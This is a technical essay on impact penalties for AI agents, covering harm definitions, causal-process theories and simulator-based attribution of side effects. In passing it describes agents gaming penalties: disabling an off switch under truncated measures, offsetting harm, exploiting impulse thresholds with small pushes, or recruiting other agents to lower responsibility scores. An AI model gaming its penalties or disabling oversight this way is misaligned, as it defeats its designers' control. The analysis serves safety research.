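The case against penalizing prevention is that helping often means preventing something. Under an absolute measure, the penalty for averting a disaster grows with the disaster's size. Armstrong and Levinstein's example of deflecting an asteroid is the extreme case. Everyday agents would face this problem more often, though with less at stake. For example, a robot that noticed a pan about to boil over would incur a smaller penalty by letting it than by preventing it.

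Penalizing a rescue is an easier mistake to correct than failing to penalize a harmful obstruction. Designers who want a rescue can ask for it and set a reward that outweighs the penalty. They cannot add a specific penalty for an obstruction that nobody foresaw, and unforeseen harms are the reason for having an impact penalty. This favours penalizing prevention by default, at least for agents with narrow tasks. The argument is weaker for agents expected to act in emergencies, since nobody can list every emergency beforehand either.

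### Counting only losses, or judging what is valuable

Truncated measures penalize losses but not improvements, and they count only losses of the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility and the future-task method both protect what the agent itself can do. The robot at the polling station can unlock the door at any time, so it has lost no options. Similarly, if an agent takes a customer's sushi and could still put it back, undiscounted truncated relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, just as it does for the rescued vase. The absolute form penalizes both taking the sushi and rescuing the vase, so neither form distinguishes helping from obstructing. The truncated form can also leave an agent free to disable its off switch.

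Measuring other people's options would separate these two cases, because the customer loses the chance to eat, while nobody loses anything when the vase survives. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases an agent's objective on a measure of human power. It predicts that such an agent would sometimes ask for confirmation before irreversible actions and would make binding commitments that people can rely on. This objective goes further than an impact penalty, since the agent is supposed to increase people's power as well as preserve it.

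A total of options can also stay the same when one option replaces another. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same although the sushi was gone. Even a perfect list of everyone's options would not show which ones matter, since locking a door removes an option whether it keeps out a burglar or a voter.

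Distinguishing the burglar from the voter requires a value judgement. Lindner and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their chemical plant example. If the penalty depends on the mass of waste released, it may favour a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. It would also discourage the plant from capturing carbon dioxide, even at no cost. The general formula for deviation measures can take values into account, because a designer can choose which value functions to compare. But a designer who could write good value functions for every state would hardly need an impact penalty, and mistakes in those functions would bring back the problem the penalty was meant to solve.

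Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and free of human values. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but they might if it was special, though the physical event is much the same. She was unsure whether learning enough about human preferences to fix the measure would be any easier than learning them in general. She did see an advantage in a separate penalty, which people could inspect more easily than a single reward that mixed everything together.

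We could also compare value directly instead of measuring change. Marklund and colleagues point out that side-effects researchers use a baseline to constrain behaviour, whereas they use theirs as a level of value for judging performance. Under this comparison, saving the vase raises the agent's result and locking the polling station lowers it. They also describe a baseline that Vanessa Kosoy proposed, the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. Under that baseline, an agent would get credit for averting a disaster only if the human would have done worse.

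## Penalties built on actual causation and harm

Comparing value shows whether people end up better or worse off, but not which of their losses the agent caused. A definition of actual cause can identify those losses, but it only gives a yes or no answer about something that has already happened. An agent choosing between actions needs a numerical score for each one in advance, which requires a scale for how bad each effect is and a way to average over what the agent does not know. In 2022, two groups published definitions of harm that provide both.

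### Loss compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues measure how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. If the agent took action $a$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\big(0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\big),$$

where $U$ is the person's utility and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default would have led to. The probability is conditional on the actual outcome, because the way a patient responded to one treatment can be evidence about how the same patient would have done without it.

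In the example of the two treatments, let survival be worth 1 and death 0. The formula gives each death under Treatment 2 a harm of 0.5, so the average over all patients is the same 0.1 as before, and Treatment 1 again does no harm. Richens and colleagues define benefit in the same way for gains. They prove that an action's expected utility minus the default's is its expected benefit minus its expected harm. For Treatment 2 this gives $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.4 - 0.1$, and for Treatment 1, $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3 - 0$. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. To break the tie, they subtract the harm a second time:

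$$V = U - \lambda h.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion. Treatment 1 is now worth 0.8 and Treatment 2 is worth $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$.

This has the form of an impact penalty with an inaction baseline and a truncated measure, except that it counts a person's losses rather than the agent's lost options. The extra weight is controversial in medicine. According to Beckers and colleagues, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating patients whenever the average effect is positive, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 0.

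A second example shows why Richens and colleagues do not simply penalize risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

- An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000, and the expected harm is about $158.
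- An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade. If its aversion to risk is strong enough, it cancels the investment.
- An assistant that penalizes harm makes the trade once $\lambda$ exceeds about 12.

The second assistant goes wrong because it counts the market's swings as its own effects, much as a starting-state baseline penalizes an agent for a shelf that falls by itself.

Richens and colleagues also prove a general result about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, every such objective favors a needlessly harmful action after at least one possible change in how actions affect outcomes, even if the agent retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another would serve the person at least as well with less expected harm. The result relies on their own definition of harm and doesn't establish how common such changes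 are. It explains why a designer cannot replace the what-if comparison with a fixed list of penalties for bad outcomes.

### The drug-dosing experiment

Richens and colleagues applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model, fitted to data from several randomized trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptom severity. The default was a dose of zero. In this model, a higher dose makes patients' responses more variable, so the dose with the best average effect leaves some patients worse off than they would have been without the drug.

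The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with $\lambda = 0$ and 17.3 mg with $\lambda = 100$. Near the best average dose, giving up 0.2% of the benefit halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

Penalizing variance would also have led to lower doses here. Richens and colleagues then changed the model so that untreated patients varied a lot and higher doses made them more alike. The variance penalty now favoured doses that were less effective and more harmful.

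These results were calculated from a model rather than measured in patients treated at the new doses. The harm figures also assume that chance factors would have affected each patient in the same way with or without the drug. A trial that gives each patient one dose cannot test this assumption.

### Alice robs Bob before Eve can

The basic formula is a but-for test, so it misses Alice's theft of Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Let $A = 1$ if Alice robs him, $E = 1$ if Eve does, and $B = 1$ if he keeps the clubs. Then

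$$E = 1 - A, \qquad B = 1 - \max(A, E).$$

With the default $A \leftarrow 0$, Eve takes the clubs and $B$ is still 0, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues therefore offer a path-specific version, which ignores the effect of Alice's act on Eve by holding $E$ at its actual value of 0. $B$ then becomes 1 under the default, and the harm is 1.

Richens and colleagues do not recommend the path-specific harm for every case, because of two stories with the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. If we score the three possible outcomes 2, 1 and 0, the path-specific harm is 1 and the ordinary harm is 0 in both stories. They use the path-specific harm for the theft and the ordinary harm for the shooting. They argue that "did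 Alice harm Bob?" can mean two things, and that whoever asks it has to specify which.

### Harm as a bad outcome that the agent caused

Beckers and colleagues start from the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and add a default utility $d$, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. Suppose the agent did $x$ and the outcome was $o$, with utility $u(o)$. The act harmed the person if the first two of these conditions hold for some alternative act $x'$, and strictly harmed them if all three do:

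- **H1.** $u(o) < d$.
- **H2.** Doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than some better outcome $o'$.
- **H3.** $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is what would really have followed from $x'$.

In H2 we may hold other facts fixed at their actual values to reach $o'$, whereas in H3 we change only the act.

Their main example is an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The autonomous car would hit it in 8 seconds, but Bob, who is in the driver's seat, would need 10 seconds to take over. The autonomous car steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a minor injury. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. The default utility is 1. Let $F = 1$ if the car steers into the fence and $K = 1$ if it hits the stationary car, so that $K = 1 - F$.

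| | $F$ | $K$ | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No steering, $K$ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No steering | 0 | 1 | 0 |

H1 holds because 0.5 is below the default. H2 holds because Bob is unhurt in the second row. H3 fails because Bob would really have been worse off, as the third row shows. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

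Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have swerved around the obstacle in time if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as a third option and he is right about his driving, this option satisfies H3 and the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues want to show that the two sides differ over which options belong in the model, and they do not try to settle the dispute.

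### Harming and failing to help

The default utility also distinguishes harming someone from failing to help them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a plain but-for account implies that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues set the default at having no clubs, so H1 fails and there is no harm. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, they set the default at having clubs, and Batman's decision harms him.

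Richens and colleagues treat the example in almost the same way, but they use a default action. If the default is for Alice to keep her clubs, she does not harm Bob by keeping them. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him. On both accounts, whether Alice harms Bob depends on what people are entitled to expect, and somebody has to put that into the model.

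A default action and a default utility can give different answers about whether an agent caused harm when someone else does the damage. Richens and colleagues imagine that Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who knows nothing of this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default utility must be higher than the utility of being robbed. But then H1 also holds for Alice, who could have prevented the robbery by giving Bob a club, so she harmed him too. If harm is measured against a default action instead, Alice did not harm Bob, because keeping her clubs was what was expected of her.

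### What each side objects to

Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues never explain how to choose which paths to ignore, which leaves the modeller free to adjust the result. They also object to comparing each action only with the default. In *Quantifying Harm*, they return to the two treatments and count each as an alternative to the other. Some patients who die after Treatment 1 would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ of patients, instead of none. Treatment 2 still harms 20%.

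Richens and colleagues reply that this compares each patient's treatment with the best one for that patient. People normally measure a medicine's harms against a placebo, and they call a medicine that works less well than another "less effective", not "harmful". This seems right for describing a medicine, but a doctor who could tell which patients needed Treatment 2 and still gave them Treatment 1 would be doing something worse than prescribing a less effective drug.

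Their most serious counterexample is about a drowning soldier whose officer has a duty to rescue him if possible. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and a second will shoot him if the officer stays. The officer stays, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we send the officer into the water while holding fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the soldier lives. The officer's staying is therefore an actual cause of the death, and H1 to H3 all hold, although the soldier would have died either way. A penalty built on this definition could penalize an agent for doing nothing about a death it could not have prevented. A ranking of what is normal might exclude the case, but the designer would have to provide one.

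Compensation causes another problem. Suppose Bob has $100, Alice steals $50 from him, and Eve then gives him $50. With a default of $100, H1 fails, so the theft counts as harmless. To count it as a harm of $50, the default would have to be at least $150, which Bob had no reason to expect. An agent could therefore escape such a penalty by offsetting its own harm, or because someone else offset it.

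Beckers and colleagues also object that a default action can never count as harmful. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that every action is trivially harmless compared with itself. That is a good answer for someone who can assess harm several times with different defaults. But a penalty has to use one default throughout training, so it never penalizes that action.

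### From a definition to a penalty

For a single known situation, *Quantifying Harm* measures the amount of harm as

$$H = \max\big(0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big),$$

taking the alternative $x'$ and outcome $o'$ that make it largest among those that satisfy the causal condition. The minimum limits the harm to what the agent could have achieved. If the customary tip is $20 but a diner has only $5 in cash and leaves $1, the waiter's loss is $4 and not $19.

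An agent that does not know the situation can average over the possibilities. With $c$ for a context, meaning a setting of everything the model takes as given, the penalized reward for an action $a$ would be

$$r(s_t, a) - \beta \sum_c P(c)\, H(a, c).$$

This is the expected harm that the agent would actually cause. Suppose a vase is worth 1 to its owner and there is an 80% chance that the shelf above it is about to fall. A robot that breaks the vase causes the breakage whether or not the shelf is about to fall, so $H$ is 1 in both contexts and the penalty is $\beta$. An inaction baseline would give a much smaller penalty.

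The next table compares the two groups' measures in four cases. The default action is to do nothing, and the default utility is 1. In the last column, the robot could have moved the vase to safety.

| Measure of harm | Car steers into fence | Car does nothing and crashes | Robot breaks doomed vase | Robot lets shelf break vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default action, all effects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
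| Default action, backup held fixed | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Default utility, harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Default utility, strict harm only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty in the second row gives the result most people would want for the vase, but it penalizes the car for choosing the lesser harm. If the car's reward is Bob's utility, steering scores $0.5 - 0.5\beta$ and crashing scores 0, so the car crashes when $\beta$ is above 1. In the third row, both actions get the same penalty, because steering deprives Bob of the chance to be unhurt and crashing deprives him of the chance to be only slightly hurt. The choice then depends only on the reward, so the car could crash if steering lowered the reward in some other way.

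The penalty in the fourth row gives the right result for the car, but it is the same whether the robot breaks the vase or fails to save it. Counting only strict harm also makes the penalty jump when the alternative changes slightly. Suppose Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1. If Eve would otherwise have stolen exactly $1, H3 holds and the harm is 1, but if she would have stolen $1.01, H3 fails and the harm is 0. An agent could therefore escape the penalty by acting only where someone else was about to do slightly more harm.

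No row gives the results most people would want in all four columns. They expect the car to protect its driver but do not expect a robot to guard every vase it passes. A designer can use different defaults for the two machines, but that again means specifying their duties by hand.

### What the penalty needs

The choice of default utility can change which action the agent chooses. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, medicine keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures the patient completely but has a small chance of killing them. Suppose this chance is 10%. If the default is 1, the formula gives an expected harm of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ for the medicine and $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ for the surgery, so an agent that minimizes harm operates. If the patient has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine's harm falls to 0 and the surgery's stays at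 0.05, so the agent prescribes the medicine.

Defaults are also hard to state precisely. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. They take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, and conclude that only killing the passer-by would do harm. That conclusion requires counting the patients' fatal prognosis as part of their current state. If the default were staying alive, the hospital would harm the five patients by doing nothing.

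Averaging the harm may not match people's preferences either. Suppose driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit carries half that risk. If a death costs a million times as much as a quick trip is worth, the slower speed is better on average, yet most people prefer to drive at the limit. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the designer replace each probability with a weight, which can be zero for very small risks. They also suggest an extra penalty when the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the general average by a set margin. Zero weights may describe drivers accurately, but they would be dangerous in an impact penalty, because an agent that ignored rare events would have no reason to leave a smoke alarm on.

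Finally, the software has to search for causes, and measuring the amount of harm is no easier in the worst case. Richens and colleagues object that even their simple dosing model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which nobody could list one by one. They also have to assume a causal model, but their basic formula requires comparing only two actions.

### Estimating harm from data and behaviour

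Trial results place the but-for harm from Treatment 2 between 0 and 0.2 but cannot fix it more exactly. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the tightest possible bounds of this kind for any action and outcome. Suppose a fraction $p_0$ of people do well under the default and a fraction $p_1$ under the action. The share who would do well under the default and badly under the action is then

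$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{harm} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1).$$

Treatment 2 has $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.8$, which gives the range above.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply the same reasoning to an AI's beliefs. They ask what an observer who sees only an agent's decisions and their results can infer about how much harm the agent expects to cause. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. The observer can then narrow the expected harm to a range but cannot determine it exactly.

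The conclusion is sound, but the paper's printed bounds on harm are wrong because they use $p_1$ where the formula needs $1 - p_1$. As printed, they bound the share of people who would do well under both actions. For Treatment 2, they would give a harm between 0.3 and 0.5, although at most 20% of the patients die.

In an appendix, Bellot and colleagues define a "causal harm gap", meant to represent accounts like that of Beckers and colleagues, on which harming means causing harm. It is the probability that decision $d_1$ would have led to the harmful outcome, given that the agent took the baseline decision $d_0$ and no harm followed. Despite its name, this is a but-for quantity, because it is computed by changing the decision without holding any other fact fixed. It has the same form as Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency.

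In the vase example, suppose again that the shelf has an 80% chance of falling, and let $d_0$ be keeping still and $d_1$ be knocking the vase over. The vase survives $d_0$ in 20% of cases, and $d_1$ breaks it in all of them. The causal harm gap is calculated over only these cases, so it is $0.2/0.2 = 1$. This is as large as the gap for a vase in no other danger, but only because the calculation leaves out the cases in which the shelf falls. If the shelf is certain to fall, no cases remain and the gap is undefined, whereas a measure of actual causation would still attribute the breakage to the robot.

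### Sequences of decisions by several agents

Both groups work mainly with single decisions, but an impact penalty has to apply to long runs in which agents respond to one another. Suppose one robot leaves a door open, and a second robot sees this, drives through and breaks a vase. To decide whether the first robot caused the breakage, the software has to predict what the second would have done if it had seen a closed door. The causal model therefore has to include how each agent chooses its actions, as well as the physics of the room.

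In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou and Singla (2022) link structural equations to a standard framework for several agents that act step by step, each seeing only part of the world. This let them apply existing definitions of actual cause to the framework. In a simulation, the definitions differed in which decisions they identified as causes, which changed how much responsibility each agent received.

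They argue that a measure of responsibility should take into account how many actual causes an agent takes part in and whether the agent can manipulate its own score. Manipulation matters even more for a penalty, because training would reward it. For example, the agents that overload the booking server could lower their scores by recruiting another agent.

Three agents that each act ten times make 30 decisions, which form too many sets to check them all. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) therefore look for causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences and concentrates on the most promising ones. They then calculate each agent's responsibility from the causes the search finds. If a penalty relied on this search, stopping too early could miss a cause and leave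 an agent's part in the harm unpenalized.

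## Penalties built on physical processes and contact

A designer could try to avoid hypothetical situations and record only what physically happened. When a robot's arm smashes a vase just before a shelf lands on the same spot, the arm pushes the vase and the shelf touches only pieces. Process theories of causation define a cause by what actually passes between objects, such as the arm's push on the vase, so a penalty based on them would seem to need no baseline and no choice of facts to hold fixed.

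### Energy, marks and conserved quantities

Fair (1979), in *Causation and the flow of energy*, identified causation with the transfer of energy and momentum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, Fair holds that A causes B if they can be redescribed in physics as objects with energy or momentum, some of which passes from A's objects to B's. García-Encinas (2004), in *Transference, or identity theories of causation?*, quotes Fair's example of two vandals. One throws a baseball through a window while the other waits, ready to throw if the first does not. The window would have broken either way, but the energy that broke it came from the first vandal.

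Wesley Salmon began with a different problem, how to distinguish causal processes from things that only look like them. When a spotlight rotates in the middle of a round building, a pulse of light travelling from the lamp to the wall is a causal process. The bright spot sweeping round the wall is not, because the spot at one place does not produce the spot at the next. Salmon's 1984 theory distinguished the two by whether they could carry a mark. A red filter in the beam turns the pulse red for the rest of its journey, but one at the wall turns the spot red only at that place.

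Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, recounts an objection from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. In her example, somebody fits a red lens to the lamp a few nanoseconds before the spot reaches the filter at the wall. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red afterwards, as if it were carrying the mark, but the lens would have turned it red even without the filter. To exclude this case, Salmon had to require that the spot would have stayed white without the filter, which added a counterfactual to a theory that was supposed to avoid them.

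Salmon therefore gave up marks and adopted a proposal by Dowe, which consists of two definitions:

- A causal process is the world-line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity. A world-line is the object's path through space and time.
- A causal interaction is an intersection of world-lines at which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

A conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge, is one whose total stays the same in a closed system. A rock flying towards a window has momentum and passes some of it to the glass. The spot on the wall has no conserved quantity, since the energy at each point belongs to the wall. Salmon added that a process must transmit the quantity, meaning it has the quantity at every point along the way without exchanging any with something else.

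Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that these theories offer no new account of causation, because the mark theory reduces to a counterfactual theory and the conserved-quantity theory reduces to Fair's. Even if that is right, it makes little difference to a designer, who would have to record the same exchanges either way.

Absences have no world-lines, so the theory treats prevention and omission as quasi-causation. Dowe defines quasi-causation with counterfactuals, which he doesn't use to define genuine causation. The definition needs extra clauses to deal with backups. Suppose you stop a billiard ball from reaching a pocket by bumping the table, and you also knock the ball with your elbow. The knock alone would have been enough, but Dowe still counts the bump as a preventer because the ball would have gone in if neither had happened.

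### Logging collisions in a simulator

A physics simulator already calculates most of what Dowe's definitions require. At each time step it finds which bodies are touching and computes the impulse between them, which is the momentum that one gives the other. Software could use these records to attribute damage as follows:

1. Save every contact, with its time, the two bodies and the impulse.
2. Note when a change of interest happens, such as a vase breaking.
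3. Find the contacts that gave the vase momentum at that moment, ignoring any that are too small to matter.
4. For each body found in this way, look for the earlier contacts that gave it its momentum, and continue until the trail reaches the agent or runs out.

Suppose a simulated vase weighs 1 kg and breaks if it receives more than 2 newton-seconds of impulse in one 0.01-second time step. The robot's arm smashes the vase where it stands, and the shelf falls on the pieces 0.2 seconds later.

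| Time | Contact | Impulse (newton-seconds) | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 s | table and vase | 0.1 | whole |
| 1.00 s | arm and vase | 3.0 | breaks |
| 1.20 s | shelf and pieces | 8.0 | already broken |

According to the log, the arm broke the vase, because the table's push only balances the vase's weight and the shelf's impulse arrives too late. If the robot had kept still, the shelf would have broken the vase at 1.20 seconds, but the software does not need to compute this. If the robot had thrown a book at the vase instead, the log would link the vase to the book and the book to the arm.

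The software has to use both the timing and the size of each impulse. If it only added up impulses, it would identify the shelf as the cause. If it ignored their size, it would also count every air molecule that hit the vase at the relevant moment. Salmon discusses a baseball and a nitrogen molecule that strike a window almost simultaneously. He compares momentum to show that the ball broke the window, without relying on the counterfactual that the window would have survived without the ball. The flying pieces have far more momentum than the molecule brought, and the ball and the pieces together have about as much as the ball had before the collision.

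This works because the two amounts are so unequal. García-Encinas quotes Dowe on a harder case, in which two hanging balls swing into two stationary ones. The first pair stops and the second pair moves off, but the conservation laws do not determine which ball gave its motion to which. A simulator needs a numerical rule for such cases, so an agent's share of the damage in a pile-up could depend on the simulator's settings.

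Contact can also link an action to an event it did not cause. In an example the encyclopedia takes from James Woodward, somebody chalks the white ball before it knocks the black one into a pocket. Processes and interactions link the chalking to the black ball, but the chalking did not cause it to sink. Similarly, a robot might dust the shelf an hour before the bracket fails. Salmon's transmission requirement correctly rules out the dusting as a cause, because the shelf had passed the duster's push on to the wall long before the shelf fell.

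Taken literally, however, the same requirement would mean that a bullet never transmits its momentum to a victim, because it always loses a little to the air. Salmon says we should ignore exchanges too small to matter, and that what counts as a single process depends on the question we are asking. This is sensible advice for a physicist, but an agent in training could exploit any fixed cut-off. If the log left out impulses below 0.2, a robot could move a vase to the edge of a table with a series of pushes of 0.15.

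The designer also has to choose which quantity to record. Momentum is conserved but, as Salmon points out, its value depends on the observer. A moving train has no momentum relative to its passengers but a great deal relative to someone beside the track. At everyday speeds, this difference doesn't affect impulses, because it adds the same amount to the momentum before and after a collision, but it does affect changes in energy. Suppose a 1 kg ball moving forwards at 2 metres per second bounces straight back off a wall inside a train travelling at 30 metres per second. For the passengers, the ball's kinetic energy is the same before and after. For someone on the ground, the ball loses 120 joules. A designer who logs energy therefore has to specify what counts as being at rest.

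Researchers have already used such transfers in training, though not as a penalty. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) describes a method that uses a simulator's physics to calculate how much energy a robot passes to an object, then trains the robot more often on the episodes with the largest transfers. This shows that the calculation is practical when a simulator supplies the physics, but it is little evidence that it would be practical in a real kitchen, where the software has no list of contacts.

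### Learning which objects interact

Software can instead learn a model of how objects normally move and use it to infer which of them affected one another. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, do this by imagining that an object is missing. Let $s$ be the current state of all the objects and $s'_j$ the next state of object $j$. Object $i$ interacts with $j$ if

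$$p(s'_j \mid s) \neq p(s'_j \mid s \circ s_i),$$

where $s \circ s_i$ is the same state with object $i$ removed.

They train a neural network to predict each object's next state, using recordings in which different objects are absent. For each pair of objects $i$ and $j$, they compare the probability the network gives to $j$'s observed next state when $i$ is present and when $i$ is hidden, and record an interaction if the difference exceeds a threshold. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects, they train another network to predict the interactions directly.

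Chuck and colleagues report that this method identified interactions more accurately than earlier methods in simulated robot tasks, including air hockey and a kitchen. They used it to select training examples in which the robot's actions affected the object it was supposed to move, which made learning up to four times as efficient. The method requires the world to be already divided into objects and, for each object, recordings of scenes without it. Chuck and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks do not provide such recordings, and suggest a substitute based on modelling how objects move when nothing acts on them.

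This is a but-for test that looks only one step ahead. At 1.00 seconds the shelf is still a fifth of a second away, so without the arm the vase would be whole at the next step, and the test attributes the breakage to the arm. If each step lasted half a second, the shelf would also break the vase within that step, and the arm's effect would be harder to detect. Short steps make the test behave like a record of contact, for the same reason that counting differences in timing helped the simple counterfactual analysis.

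The test can also handle two arms that hit the vase together, if the state is described in enough detail. Without one arm, the vase still breaks, but its pieces fly off in a different direction. If the software recorded only whether the vase was whole, the test would detect no effect from either arm.

Earlier work by Seitzer and colleagues asks whether an agent is in a position to affect an object. Their measure for object $j$ in state $s$ is

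$$C^j(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(s'_j \mid s, a)\,\|\,P(s'_j \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the average is over actions $a$ chosen at random. The measure is zero if the object's next state does not depend on the action. To estimate it, they train a network to predict the object's next position, run it on 64 random actions, and compare each prediction with the average.

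They tested the measure in a simple task, where an agent slides an object by colliding with it, and in a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object. The table shows how often each method ranked a state in which the agent had influence above one in which it did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Sliding task | Pick-and-place task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.97 |
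| Uncertainty about the object's next state | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Contacts reported by the simulator | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention weights of a neural network | 0.42 | 0.46 |

In the pick-and-place task, the correct answers came from a rule about how far the arm could move in one step, so the arm counted as having influence even when it could have touched the object but did not. The low scores for contact therefore do not show that contact is a poor guide to what an agent has done.

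Seitzer and colleagues state that the measure cannot determine whether an individual action was a cause, which is its main weakness as an impact penalty. If a robot stands beside a vase and half of its possible actions would break it, the measure is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whether the robot breaks the vase or backs away. If the shelf is certain to break the vase in the same step, the measure is 0, even if the robot also hits the vase.

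With this quantity as its only reward, a robot arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air. Penalizing the same quantity would presumably teach a robot to keep away from objects. This might be useful around fragile ones, but it would also penalize a dishwashing robot the whole time it was washing dishes.

### Nudging an object instead of removing it

The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues developed another test while studying how people judge the causes of collisions between balls. Their test for a "how-cause" asks whether a candidate affected the details of an outcome, such as its exact time and place. In a simulator, it works like this:

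1. Replay the events exactly, but shift the candidate object slightly before the outcome happens.
2. Record the outcome in fine detail.
3. Count the object as a how-cause if the details have changed.

If we shift the arm by a millimetre, the vase breaks into slightly different pieces, but shifting the shelf by a millimetre changes nothing about the break because the shelf has not yet arrived. The test therefore picks out the arm, as the log does, but by rerunning events. It is a small-scale version of Lewis's idea that a cause influences how its effect happens, so it has the same trouble with gusts of wind and Smart Rocks.

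The how-cause test does have an advantage when a small push releases a lot of energy. Suppose the arm tips the vase off a table with an impulse of 0.3 newton-seconds, and the vase falls 0.8 metres. The push supplies about 0.045 joules and gravity supplies 7.8, so the arm contributes less than 1% of the energy with which the vase hits the floor. If we use the log to trace the largest transfers, we find gravity rather than the robot. But the arm still passes the how-cause test, because shifting it changes where and when the vase lands.

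Loosening a shelf's bracket is similar. If the robot loosens the bracket a moment earlier, the shelf falls a moment earlier and the details of the breakage change. The test fails if the robot switches off a smoke alarm weeks before a fire, because switching it off a second earlier would not change how the kitchen burns.

### Where transfers and harm come apart

Energy transferred is a poor measure of how much an act matters. The blow that broke the 1 kg vase gave it about 4.5 joules. A 100-watt motor uses 360,000 joules in an hour, nearly all of which ends up as heat and noise. If a robot ran that motor for an hour, a penalty on energy transferred would be as large as for 80,000 such blows. A trivial transfer can also have serious consequences. Pressing a button to approve a demolition takes no more force than pressing the one beside it to refuse.

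Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, considers the objection that transmission is everywhere, since, for example, nearby objects constantly exchange light. He replies that such exchanges are real causes but seldom worth mentioning, and that the effect we want to explain determines which process is relevant. If we ask why a vase broke, we can ignore the warmth of the robot's motor. This helps when we already have an effect to explain, but someone designing a penalty must first choose which of the agent's countless effects to count.

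Kistler also suggests that an ordinary causal claim has two parts. If Bob's coughing woke Carol, a physical process led from the cough to her waking, and coughing is the kind of event that makes a difference to whether people wake. A designer could adapt this idea by having the software first check for a trail of contacts from the robot to the vase, and then use a deviation measure to find how much a blow like that would matter in a copy of the room without the shelf. In the room with two vases, the penalty for breaking the doomed one would then be the full 0.5. The heat from the motor would add no penalty, since it puts no state out of reach. Someone would still have to decide what to leave out of the copy, which is much like choosing a blueprint in Hall's analysis of production.

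The combination does not help when no physical process connects the agent to the effect. The disconnection argument, that many causes work only by removing a barrier, applies to all these theories, and so does the opposite case, in which an agent adds a barrier. If a robot parks in front of a window and a plant dies for lack of sunlight, the robot has passed nothing to the plant. The test by Chuck and colleagues would detect the robot while it blocks the light, because removing it would change the plant's next state. The test would not detect a barrier that the agent has already taken away, because the barrier is no longer there to remove.

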